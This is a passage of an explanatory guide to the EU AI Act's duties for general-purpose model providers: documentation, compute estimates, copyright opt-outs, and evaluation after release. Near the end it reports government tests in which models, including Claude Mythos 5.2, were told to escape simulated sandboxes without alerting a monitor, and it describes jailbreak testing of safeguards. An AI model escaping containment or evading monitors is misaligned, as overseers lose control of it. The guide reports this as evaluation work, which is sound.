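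The provider must also review the framework itself at least every 12 months, counted from release. If Birch's provider confirms its framework on 1 June 2026, the first review is due four months later, on 6 October. The review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the provider has followed it. If the provider is likely to fall short again, it must draw up a remediation plan, which can include the steps it has not yet completed.

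The provider should also contact the AI Office early. In its Guidelines, the Commission asked companies that expected difficulties in August 2025 to tell the Office how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration for those that had never released a systemic-risk model. That offer concerned models already trained or planned at the time, but a provider that unexpectedly comes under Article 55 has the same reason to contact the Office. The Commission recommends that providers that have not signed the Code compare their measures with it. They can use this comparison to list the steps they missed and explain what they have done instead.

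### Responsibilities and resources

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns how a provider is organised, so the provider can meet it in full at any time. The provider must assign responsibility for overseeing how it manages systemic risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that the work is adequate. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

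The Code presumes the following arrangement to be sufficient. A board committee oversees the work, and the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks in their own areas. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and an internal auditor or similar person provides assurance. Smaller companies may give the oversight role to a single board member. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on these four responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

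Commitment 8 also requires a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk and report concerns without retaliation. Building that culture takes longer than appointing a risk officer. An officer appointed in June 2026 is too late to question Birch's release, but can challenge the decision to keep offering the model and review every later version before release.

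## Can the technical documentation be written after training?

A provider can write most of the technical documentation after training, because most of it describes the finished model. The provider can also estimate the computation, training time and energy use if it kept a few basic figures. Without records made at the time, it may be unable to explain why it made particular design choices, how it selected its data or how earlier versions performed.

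Providers may have to write documentation after release for different reasons. Alder's provider released the model in March 2025 and has until 2 August 2027 to document it. Birch's provider needed the general documentation at release in October 2025, and had to add the part that applies only to systemic-risk models when Birch passed the compute threshold in April 2026. A provider that loses its exemption for an open-source model may have to write both parts at once.

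### What the annexes require

Section 1 of Annex XI to the EU AI Act lists the minimum documentation for all general-purpose models, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Section 2 adds three items for models with systemic risk. Annex XII has a shorter list of what a provider must give to companies that build the model into their own AI systems (downstream providers).

| Item | Annex XI | Annex XII | How the provider can supply it after training |
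|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable AI systems | 1(1)(a) | 1(a) | Write it now |
| Acceptable use policy and licence | 1(1)(b), (f) | 1(b), (h) | Copy the existing documents |
| Release date and distribution | 1(1)(c) | 1(c) | Look up the release |
| Architecture and number of parameters | 1(1)(d) | 1(f) | Read them from the model's files |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | 1(1)(e) | 1(g), 2(b) | Read them from the files or test the model |
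| Hardware, software and instructions for integration | 1(2)(a) | 1(d), (e), 2(a) | Write it now |
| Training methods, design choices and the reasons for them | 1(2)(b) | – | Use records or memories |
| Type, origin and curation of the data | 1(2)(c) | 2(c) | Inspect the data if they still exist, or use records |
| Amount and selection of data, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | 1(2)(c) | – | Use records, and estimate the amount |
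| Computation and training time | 1(2)(d) | – | Estimate them |
| Energy | 1(2)(e) | – | Estimate it from the computation |
| Evaluation methods and results | 2(1) | – | Test the released model again, and use records for earlier results |
| Adversarial testing, fine-tuning and other adaptations | 2(2) | – | Use records |
| How the software components fit together | 2(3) | – | Write it now |

Everything in Annex XII except the information on training data describes the model as it is today. Article 53(1)(b) also requires the provider to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which the provider can still learn by testing the model. If the provider still knows where the training data came from and how it processed them, it can meet Article 53(1)(b) in full from the day it finishes the document. A company that chose Alder for a product in 2025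 had to do so without this information, but it can still use the document to meet its own duties for that product.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's Transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form that combines Section 1 of Annex XI with Annex XII. Signatories may use the form or record the same information in another way. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Downstream providers receive their items without having to ask. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests them, and each request must be limited to what is strictly necessary for the task.

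The AI Office gets more precise figures than the national authorities do. It receives the training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25, while the national authorities receive only the order of magnitude. It receives the training time in days, while they receive a range such as three to six months. A rough reconstruction may therefore be good enough for a national authority but not for the AI Office.

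The form's recommended descriptions are short, at 400 words on the training process, 300 on how the provider obtained and selected its data, and 200 on why it made its main design choices. A provider with poor records may be able to write 200 accurate words after interviewing the engineers who made those choices.

Signatories must have this information ready at release. They must answer further questions from downstream providers within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The AI Office sets the deadline for its own requests. Two weeks is probably too short to reconstruct the history of a dataset, so a provider that starts its documentation late should not wait for the first question.

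Signatories must update the documentation when the information changes and keep the old version until ten years after the model's release. If Alder's provider signs the Code and completes its documentation on 2 August 2027, it must keep that version until 10 March 2035, a little over seven and a half years. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to keep additional documentation on systemic-risk models, including detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after release. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

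Signatories must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk management. They may leave this evidence scattered across emails and minutes and compile it only when the AI Office requests it, but the emails and minutes must still exist at that point. A company that automatically deletes internal messages after 90 days should therefore change that setting as soon as it expects Article 55 to apply.

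These retention periods do not expressly cover the raw training logs. A provider that deletes its logs after completing the form may still comply with them, but can no longer check its figures if the AI Office questions them.

### Reconstructing the training compute

Training compute is the most important figure to reconstruct, because the law uses it to presume systemic risk. For large dense language models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, the European Commission gives this approximation:

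C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (mainly the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Suppose a company released a model in November 2025 with 100 billion parameters, after training it on 12 trillion tokens:

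6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

This is below the threshold of 10^25. But 8 trillion of the 12 trillion tokens were artificial text that the company generated with a 200-billion-parameter model and never published. The Commission counts the computation that went into generating private training data. Generating text involves running the larger model without adjusting its weights, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

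2 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 3.2 × 10^24 operations

The total is 1.04 × 10^25, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The second formula is not in the Guidelines, but it follows from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Kaplan and colleagues, the paper the Commission cites for the first formula. The computation used to train the larger model does not count, because the Commission excludes the training of "parent" models in distillation.

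The company can count the 100 billion parameters in the released model, but whether it can recover the other figures depends on what it kept. If it deleted the training data but kept the settings of the training run, it can calculate the number of training tokens by multiplying the number of steps by the tokens in each step. For example, 750,000 steps of 16 million tokens make 12 trillion tokens.

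If the company kept the data but not the settings, it may not know how many times the model went through the data. One example in the Guidelines is a model with 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of 61 billion tokens. It went through the dataset 164 times, processing about 10 trillion tokens. A provider that had only the dataset and assumed a single pass would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

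In the invented case, the company needs its text-generation logs to determine whether the model is above the threshold. The Commission also counts text that a provider generates and then discards. If the company had generated 16 trillion tokens and trained only on the best 8 trillion, the generation would have taken 6.4 × 10^24 operations and brought the total to 1.36 × 10^25. The training data contain only the text that the company kept, so without the logs the company would miss half of the generation. If it generated the text through another company's API, it may also not know how many parameters that company's model had.

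The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so the true total for an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 could be between about 7.3 × 10^24 and 1.35 × 10^25. Part of that range is below the threshold, but the company must still notify the Commission because the Guidelines base the duty to notify on the estimate itself.

The company cannot use the margin to justify leaving out the artificial data. If it reported 7.2 × 10^24, the true total would be 44% higher than its estimate. Adding 30% to that estimate gives only 9.4 × 10^24, so the company would see no sign that it might be above the threshold.

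The definition of training compute also changes when a model becomes a systemic-risk model. For other general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to changing the weights, which here is 7.2 × 10^24 operations. The broader total is used for systemic-risk models and for deciding whether a model is one. A company could therefore correctly document 7.2 × 10^24 operations under the narrower definition and still overlook that its model had passed the threshold.

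### Starting from the hardware

If the token counts are missing, the provider can instead estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of processors by the time they were used, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. For Nvidia H100 chips, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an average speed of 50% of that peak, so an invoice for 4 million chip-hours corresponds to about 7.1 × 10^24 operations. The estimate would be 5.0 × 10^24 if the chips averaged 35% of their peak speed, and 8.5 × 10^24 if they averaged 60%.

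An invoice may also cover model evaluations and failed experiments, which the provider does not have to count. To separate them from training, the provider needs to know which jobs ran on which chips.

The same invoice can also be used to estimate energy use. If each chip drew 0.7 kilowatts, the chips used 2,800 megawatt-hours, not including cooling and other equipment. Annex XI expressly allows a provider that does not know the energy consumption to estimate it from the computing resources used. If the provider lacks information essential for an estimate because a cloud or hardware company holds it, the provider can write "N/A" in the Code's form and state what kind of information is missing.

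The European Commission can set calculation methods for compute and energy through a delegated act. If no such act exists, signatories describe the method they used.

### What only records can supply

The provider can reconstruct what it did more easily than why it did it. Suppose Alder's provider removed web pages that scored below 0.4 on an automatic quality test. If the code still exists, the provider can describe the filter precisely and rerun it. But the code may not show why the provider chose 0.4, or whether anyone considered how the filter would affect texts in smaller languages. Engineers who remember the reasons can supply them, and the provider should record that they did so from memory in 2027.

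For this duty, lost records are a bigger problem than measures never taken. The Code's form has fields for the methods, "if any", used to detect illegal content, personal data and bias in the training data. A provider that used none can truthfully say so, although that answer may raise questions under other duties. A provider that used several methods but no longer knows which ones can't complete the fields.

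The Commission's concession for older models does not clearly cover the technical documentation, which it does not mention. Under the concession, providers explain missing information in the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. Annex XI requires information on the data "where applicable", but that phrase fits a model that had no validation data better than one whose provider deleted the records.

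A provider of a small model could reasonably argue that brief documentation is enough, because the documentation need only be appropriate to the model's size and risk profile, and the Code's form recommends only a few hundred words on each subject. This argument is weaker for a model with systemic risk, whose risk profile calls for more detail. If important records are gone, the provider can meet Article 53(1)(a) only in part. It should complete the remaining items, mark estimates and recollections as such, and explain each gap.

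### When an open-source model loses its exemption

A provider that loses the open-source exemption may have to write the required documents from scratch, although it should already have some of the information they must contain. To qualify for the exemption, it had to publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. Even while exempt, it had to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

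The missing information is probably about the training process, compute, energy and testing. Published weights reveal little of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The developers may still have those recipes.

Suppose the company in the compute example released its model under a free and open-source licence. It left the artificial data out of its compute count, believed the model was below the threshold, and wrote no documentation. The model had in fact passed the threshold before release, so the exemption never applied and the company has been in breach of both duties since November 2025. An exempt provider has less reason to keep detailed logs, but this company needed them to find out whether it was exempt.

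Some providers of open-weight models never qualified for the exemption. They should have written the documentation by release or, for older models, must write it by August 2027. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Charging for access to the model also rules out the exemption.

### Documenting a modified model

Article 53 only requires Dogwood's provider to document its modification of Alder. According to a recital to the Act, the provider can do this by adding information about its changes, including new sources of training data, to the existing documentation. In the Code's form, the provider would name Alder and the version it used.

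Alder's documentation may not exist yet, because its provider has until August 2027 to write it. For the eleven months after Dogwood's release, the authorities may be able to obtain a description of the modification, which used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but not of Alder's original training, which used 4 × 10^25. Neither company would be in breach. Dogwood's provider must still document its evaluations under Article 55, which cover the whole model.

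### How complete are developers' records?

The best available evidence covers what developers publish, which may be much less than they have on file. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

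| Subject of the indicators | Points available | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, compute and methods used to build the model | 34 | 9.2 | 0 | 34 |
| The model itself and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 | 28 |
| Use of the model after release | 36 | 17.8 | 7 | 33 |

Companies disclosed the least about how they built their models, which is also the hardest subject to document after training. Midjourney and Mistral scored no points on this subject, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI scored at most three. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used in the final training run. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared no information about the data they used.

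The companies may have the records despite these scores. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, and a signatory can complete the Model Documentation Form without publishing any of it. After Wan and colleagues sent the companies their first scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 disclosures each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. The seven companies that prepared their own reports had four weeks to do so, with up to two more on request. Some of the information evidently existed, and the companies could find it fairly quickly.

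Commercial incentives may explain part of the difference. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that mainly serve other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for transparency about how they built their models. Business customers may demand this information, although IBM's very high score greatly raises the average of the four.

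The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new, so the fall is weak evidence that record-keeping has become worse. AI21 Labs is a clearer case. In 2024 it published its training compute, 6 × 10^23 operations, and an energy estimate of 570 to 760 megawatt-hours. In 2025 it published neither figure for its flagship model, though it had shown it could produce such figures.

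The index assessed the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so those on the EU market by then fall under the August 2027 deadline. Their providers still have eight months to interview the people who trained the models and save any remaining logs.

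## Can the copyright and training-data duties be met after training?

A provider can adopt a copyright policy at any time, but it cannot go back and respect opt-outs it ignored when collecting its training data. Whether it can still write the public summary of that data depends on its records.

Designation as a systemic-risk model does not start or change the copyright and training-data duties in points (c) and (d) of Article 53(1). Birch's provider had to meet both at release in October 2025, and Alder's provider has until August 2027.

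### How rightsholders opt out

Developers have to copy works to train a model on them, and in the EU copying a protected work normally requires permission. Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790, on copyright in the digital single market, makes an exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and the like. The person making the copies must have lawful access to the works. The exception does not apply if the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" this use "in an appropriate manner", which for works published online includes machine-readable notices (Article 4(3)). Many websites use robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated programs, called crawlers, may not collect.

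A German case against the dataset maker LAION shows why the date of collection matters. The first court suggested that an opt-out notice in ordinary language could count as machine-readable if technology existed that could detect it. *Text and Data Mining for AI Training*, an article by the law firm Hannes Snellman, reports that the Higher Regional Court disagreed. It held that machines must be able to interpret the notice, and that the claimant had not shown its notice met this standard in 2021. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. If the same approach applies to model providers, a provider checking whether it ignored valid opt-outs needs the notices as they stood when its crawler visited, and websites may have changed them since.

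The opt-out predates the AI Act, since member states had to apply the Directive from June 2021. The Act added the duty to have a policy for respecting the opt-out. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, interprets this duty as applying wherever the provider trained the model.

### Having a policy and respecting opt-outs

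Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to "put in place a policy". On a narrow reading, a provider that adopts a good policy today complies in full, and any opt-outs it ignored earlier are a matter for the copyright courts. But the Commission has expressly excused some providers of older models from retraining them, which would be unnecessary if the duty covered only future conduct. If the duty also covers past training, a provider that ignored opt-outs can meet it only in part.

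The Code's copyright chapter divides the work into five measures.

| Measure | What signatories must do | Can a provider do it for a model already released? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | Describe the policy in a single document, keep it current, follow it and assign responsibility for it | Yes, from the day it adopts the policy |
| 1.2 Lawful access | Not bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, and avoid websites known for persistent, large-scale piracy | Only for data it collects from now on |
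| 1.3 Opt-outs | Follow robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable notices | Only for data it collects from now on |
| 1.4 Outputs | Add safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright, and prohibit infringing uses | Yes for a hosted model, but not for copies that others have downloaded |
| 1.5 Complaints | Name a contact for rightsholders and deal with their complaints | Yes |

Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply when a provider crawls the web, but they don't clearly require it to recheck old data before reusing it. Suppose Alder's provider collected a newspaper's articles in 2023, the newspaper opted out in 2024, and the provider wants to use the articles to improve Alder in 2027. It would be safer to check the stored data against current opt-outs first, because further training normally involves making new copies.

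A signatory can also follow the Code and still infringe copyright, because a rightsholder might validly opt out in a way that Measure 1.3 doesn't cover. The measure covers robots.txt, state-of-the-art protocols that rightsholders widely use and, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* explains, protocols that standards bodies have adopted. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* raised a similar problem with a draft that required only "best efforts" for some protocols, although the Directive's opt-out is absolute. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 on which protocols providers should follow.

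Measure 1.4 is easier to meet after training than the measure it replaced. An earlier draft dealt with memorisation, which occurs when a model learns a work so closely during training that it can reproduce it. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reports that the drafters reconsidered this because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. The final measure concerns what a model generates, which the provider of a hosted model can start filtering at any time.

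### The public summary of training content

Providers must write the summary on the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), whereas following the Code is voluntary. The form covers data from all stages of training, whether or not copyright protects them.

| Subject | What the provider must publish | What it needs if it writes the summary late |
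|---|---|---|
| Size | A broad range for each type of content (for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more) | A rough estimate |
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, and a general description of the rest | A list of the datasets |
| Private datasets | Whether it licensed any from rightsholders, and a description of other private data | Contracts and purchase records |
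| Data from websites | Its crawlers, how they behaved, when they ran, what they collected and a list of the main domains | Crawl logs, or data that still carry their web addresses |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and which services the data came from | Records of the data used |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated the data | Generation records |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Records or recollections |

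The list of domains is likely to be the hardest part to reconstruct. It must contain the top 10% of the domains the provider took training data from, ranked by amount of content. If a crawler collected usable pages from 5 million domains, the list has 500,000 entries. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so it would list 1,000 here. If the provider stored only the text and deleted the web addresses, it can't rank the domains.

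Public datasets are easier to list after training, because most developers will remember which large ones they used. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every public text dataset above 300 billion tokens.

In the training-data summary, the provider must describe the measures it took before training to respect opt-outs. If it took none, it can still complete this field truthfully by saying so, but that gives rightsholders evidence against it. One purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

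The provider must publish the summary when it releases the model, on its website and wherever it distributes the model publicly. If it later trains the model on data that the summary doesn't cover, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data require a materially significant change. For example, if Alder's provider publishes its summary on 2 August 2027 and continues to train Alder on new data, the first update is due by 2 February 2028. But if it adds a very large archive of news articles in October 2027, it should update the summary then.

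For models released before 2 August 2025, the European Commission accepts gaps in the summary where the provider cannot supply information "despite their best efforts", because the information is unavailable or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must state and justify each gap in the summary. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this rule and also limits it to those older models.

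Birch's provider has no such concession, although the form is flexible in places. Any provider may write "not known" for the dates on which someone else collected a public dataset, and must describe national or demographic features of the data only if the information is readily available. The form has no similar allowance for a missing list of domains. If Birch's provider has lost the addresses, it can meet the duty only in part, and should publish everything else and explain what is missing. A provider with good records can meet the duty in full from the day it publishes, even if it is late.

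### When providers need not retrain a model

The European Commission's concession on retraining and unlearning, for models released before 2 August 2025, is in paragraph 111 of the Guidelines. Any one of its three conditions is enough:

1. It is "not possible to do this for actions performed in the past".
2. Some of the information about the training data is not available.
3. Retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

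A provider that does not know which pages it used cannot tell which rightsholders had opted out, so it does not know what to remove.

The condition about past actions is harder to interpret. A company with enough money can nearly always repeat a training run, and the wording about disproportionate burden covers the cost of retrieving information, not retraining. Suppose Alder's provider kept a complete list of its sources and finds that 2% of the pages carried a valid opt-out. It could train again on the other 98%. Paragraph 111, read literally, gives this provider no clear excuse, although a new run would cost about as much as the first and would produce a different model.

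On a broader reading, no provider can undo its earlier copying, whatever it now does to the model. Almost every older model would then qualify, and the other two conditions would add little. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, takes the middle position that providers need not retrain or unlearn if this is "not feasible". This test is workable because it takes the cost of retraining into account, but it goes beyond the Commission's wording.

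A provider that relies on the relief must disclose and justify each case in both its copyright policy and its public summary of training content. If it has lost crawl records, it could explain which data they concerned, when and why it lost them, and how it searched for them. Saying only that the model is old would hardly count as a justification. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy but does not require it, so rightsholders may see the explanation only in the public summary of training content.

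### Does the relief cover later models?

The relief depends on the date of release. It covers Cedar, which came out in February 2025, even though the European Commission designated it in October 2026. It does not cover Birch. For models released later, the Commission offers providers support but does not mention retraining.

This can produce odd results, because Birch's provider may also have collected all its data before August 2025 and would find it just as hard to remove as Alder's provider would. But the EU published the Act in July 2024, which gave Birch's provider more than a year before release to check its data and start keeping records, so the Commission could reasonably expect more of it than of Alder's provider.

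Birch's provider does not necessarily have to retrain. Neither Article 53 nor the Guidelines expressly requires retraining, and the provider can still argue that the law cannot require what is impossible or disproportionate, though it cannot cite a promise from the Commission.

Dogwood's provider does not qualify for the relief either, but it does not have to account for the gaps in Alder's records, because its copyright and training-data duties cover only the data it added.

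### Does the relief reach Article 55?

Paragraph 111 refers to retraining and unlearning in general and does not name Article 53. Paragraph 110 concerns providers' difficulties with all their obligations under the Act. A provider could therefore argue that the relief also limits its duty to mitigate systemic risks.

The details suggest that the Commission did not mean to limit risk mitigation. Two of the three conditions concern information about training data, and providers must disclose gaps in the documents required by points (c) and (d) of Article 53(1). If the Commission had meant to limit risk mitigation, it would probably have required an explanation in the documents on systemic risk, such as the Model Report.

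The difference matters because developers can use unlearning for safety as well as for copyright. Suppose an evaluation in 2027 finds that Alder gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, and its provider no longer has the records needed to trace this ability to particular texts. The provider may be excused from removing those texts' influence for copyright purposes. But missing records are a poor reason to leave a dangerous capability in place, and the provider can test for the capability without them. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to reduce the risk, by unlearning or another safeguard.

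### Do the weights contain copies of the works?

A provider that ignored an opt-out during training may still be infringing copyright today if the works remain stored in the model's weights. Courts have begun to rule on this question in disputes between rightsholders and AI companies.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, against OpenAI. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the case concerned only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the parties agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. ChatGPT could reproduce them almost word for word without internet access. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* explains that the court therefore inferred that the weights contained the lyrics. It held that storing them there was a reproduction under copyright law, even though nobody can read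 them directly in the weights. The text and data mining exception did not apply, because keeping the lyrics in the model was not necessary for analysing them. OpenAI has appealed.

The same court applied this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the song generator Suno. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, GEMA entered the lyrics, title and style of six songs and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Some of the results closely resembled the original melodies. Suno argued that its weights held only mathematical patterns and had no room for even 1% of the training data, and that users were responsible for any resemblance. The court replied that GEMA's claim covered only these six songs, not all the training data. It reasoned that the melodies must have come from the model because the prompts contained none. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file,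 which also discards part of a recording.

Suno also argued that complying with the AI Act justified its conduct. The court rejected this because Article 53 refers to copyright law without changing it, and the public summary exists to help rightsholders, not to replace licences. The judgment is not final.

The English High Court ruled differently in Getty Images v Stability AI in 2025. It held that an image generator's weights were the product of learned statistical patterns and not an infringing copy. But as MediaLaws notes, that case depended on the legal nature of the weights under a UK statute, whereas GEMA had shown that OpenAI's model could reproduce particular works. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. GEMA's 176 repetitions might fail such a test.

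Google makes a similar argument to Suno's in Like Company v Google (C-250/25), the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, claims that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. It argues that the mining exception does not cover the training, because this use harms it economically and was not for scientific research. Google replies that Gemini does not store copies and generates new text from probabilities, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026), which Google funded, adds that even if training did involve temporary copying, the exception would permit it unless the rightsholder had validly opted out.

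Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union in this case, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he wants the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, partly because nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles. He still considers that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. He warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have started their deliberations. If they reject the questions as he advises, they will not decide whether weights contain copies, which will leave that question to the national courts for now.

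His general view is compatible with part of the Munich rulings, which also accept that the exception can cover training. It is harder to reconcile with the Munich court's holding in the Suno judgment that training on protected works falls outside the exception altogether if current technology cannot prevent memorisation. Under that holding, a provider could have infringed copyright even if it had respected every opt-out.

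The public summary may not give other rightsholders the evidence that Like Company lacked. The form does not require providers to list individual works, and a small website may not be among the top 10% of domains. The European Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect providers' trade secrets. It recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary, and the AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work.

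### What a continuing copy would change

If the Munich court is right, a provider that keeps a model with memorised songs on German servers is reproducing those songs now. Neither a new copyright policy nor a filter that blocks outputs would end the infringement, because the copy would remain in the weights. The provider could still buy a licence from the rightsholders, stop using the model in Germany, or try to make the model unlearn the songs. On the court's reasoning, a model that can no longer reproduce a work would not contain a copy of it, but current unlearning methods may not remove a work completely.

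The relief in paragraph 111 would give the provider little help in such a case, because a copy that still exists is harder to describe as an action "performed in the past". The Guidelines also concern only the AI Act, so the Commission could accept that Alder's provider need not retrain Alder, and a German court could still order the provider to stop using the model as it is.

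## Can evaluation and adversarial testing be done after release?

A provider can evaluate a released model as long as it can run the model. Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Nothing in that wording depends on records from training, so the provider can meet the duty in full for the versions people use now. But it usually can't recover results it failed to collect during training.

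Agreed protocols are still rare. The US standards agency, NIST, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do. For now, the Code has the most detailed requirements for providers.

### What the Code asks of an evaluation

Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice, so the standard rises over time. A provider that signs the Code and tests Alder in 2027 must use methods that are state of the art in 2027, even though Alder dates from 2025.

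| Requirement | What it involves | Can the provider meet it after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable methods (Measure 3.2) | Question sets, practical tasks, adversarial attacks, studies of uplift, and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | In full |
| Rigour (Appendix 3.1) | Accurate results that hold outside the test and that others can reproduce | In full, but a check for leaked test questions may need the training data |
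| Elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | Serious work to draw out everything the model can do | In full if the provider can run a version with few or no safeguards |
| Tests of safeguards (Appendix 3.3) | Attempts to bypass, disable or subvert them | In full |
| Qualified teams (Appendix 3.4) | Expertise, deep access to the model, time and computing power | In full |
| Outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5) | Independent tests for the provider's risk assessment | In full for a new assessment |
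| Lighter tests during development (Measure 1.2) | Quick checks at set points, such as after a given amount of training | Only on saved earlier versions |

A PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the relevant field can show that a team is qualified. The team also needs engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Under the Code, an evaluation period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

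The provider also needs outside evaluators, unless its model is no riskier than a safe reference model or it fails to find suitable evaluators. The search can be a public call open for 20 business days. If the provider finds nobody suitable, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

Suppose Birch's provider opens such a call on 20 April 2026, the day Birch passes the compute threshold, and then gives the chosen evaluators 20 business days. Their results would arrive in mid-June at the earliest, about eight weeks after the Article 55 duties begin. The provider could run its own tests in the meantime.

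### How to test a released model

The provider starts by choosing a risk and a scenario. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the provider describes who could cause harm and how. Birch's provider might consider a small criminal group that uses Birch to break into a hospital's network. Because Birch is already in use, the provider can base the scenario on misuse it has already seen and the tools customers have connected to Birch.

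The testers then need a version of Birch with as few safeguards as possible. If they used only the public version, they might mistake a refusal for an inability to plan the attack. Many developers keep a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. A provider that lacks this version can create one by fine-tuning a copy of the released model and switching off the filters on its servers.

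Testers use this version to measure capability. They give it the tools and computing power a real attacker would have, set it practical tasks such as breaking into a simulated network, and compare its results with those of human experts. They also have to decide how to count refusals, which can greatly change the result.

For example, in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published tests in which it told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives the figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes it attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, and it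 refused in 64% of its test runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, counting refusals as failures would lower its success rate there to about 16%.

Finally, the testers attack the public version's safeguards by trying to get the same dangerous help with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. If customers can fine-tune the model, the testers try that too. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although they could still bypass every system in some way.

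Resistance to jailbreaks is less informative for an open-weight model. In its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, NIST's AI centre, CAISI (2026), noted that people who run such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards withstand prompts. Tests in which evaluators retrain the weights are more realistic for these models.

### Two evaluations made after release

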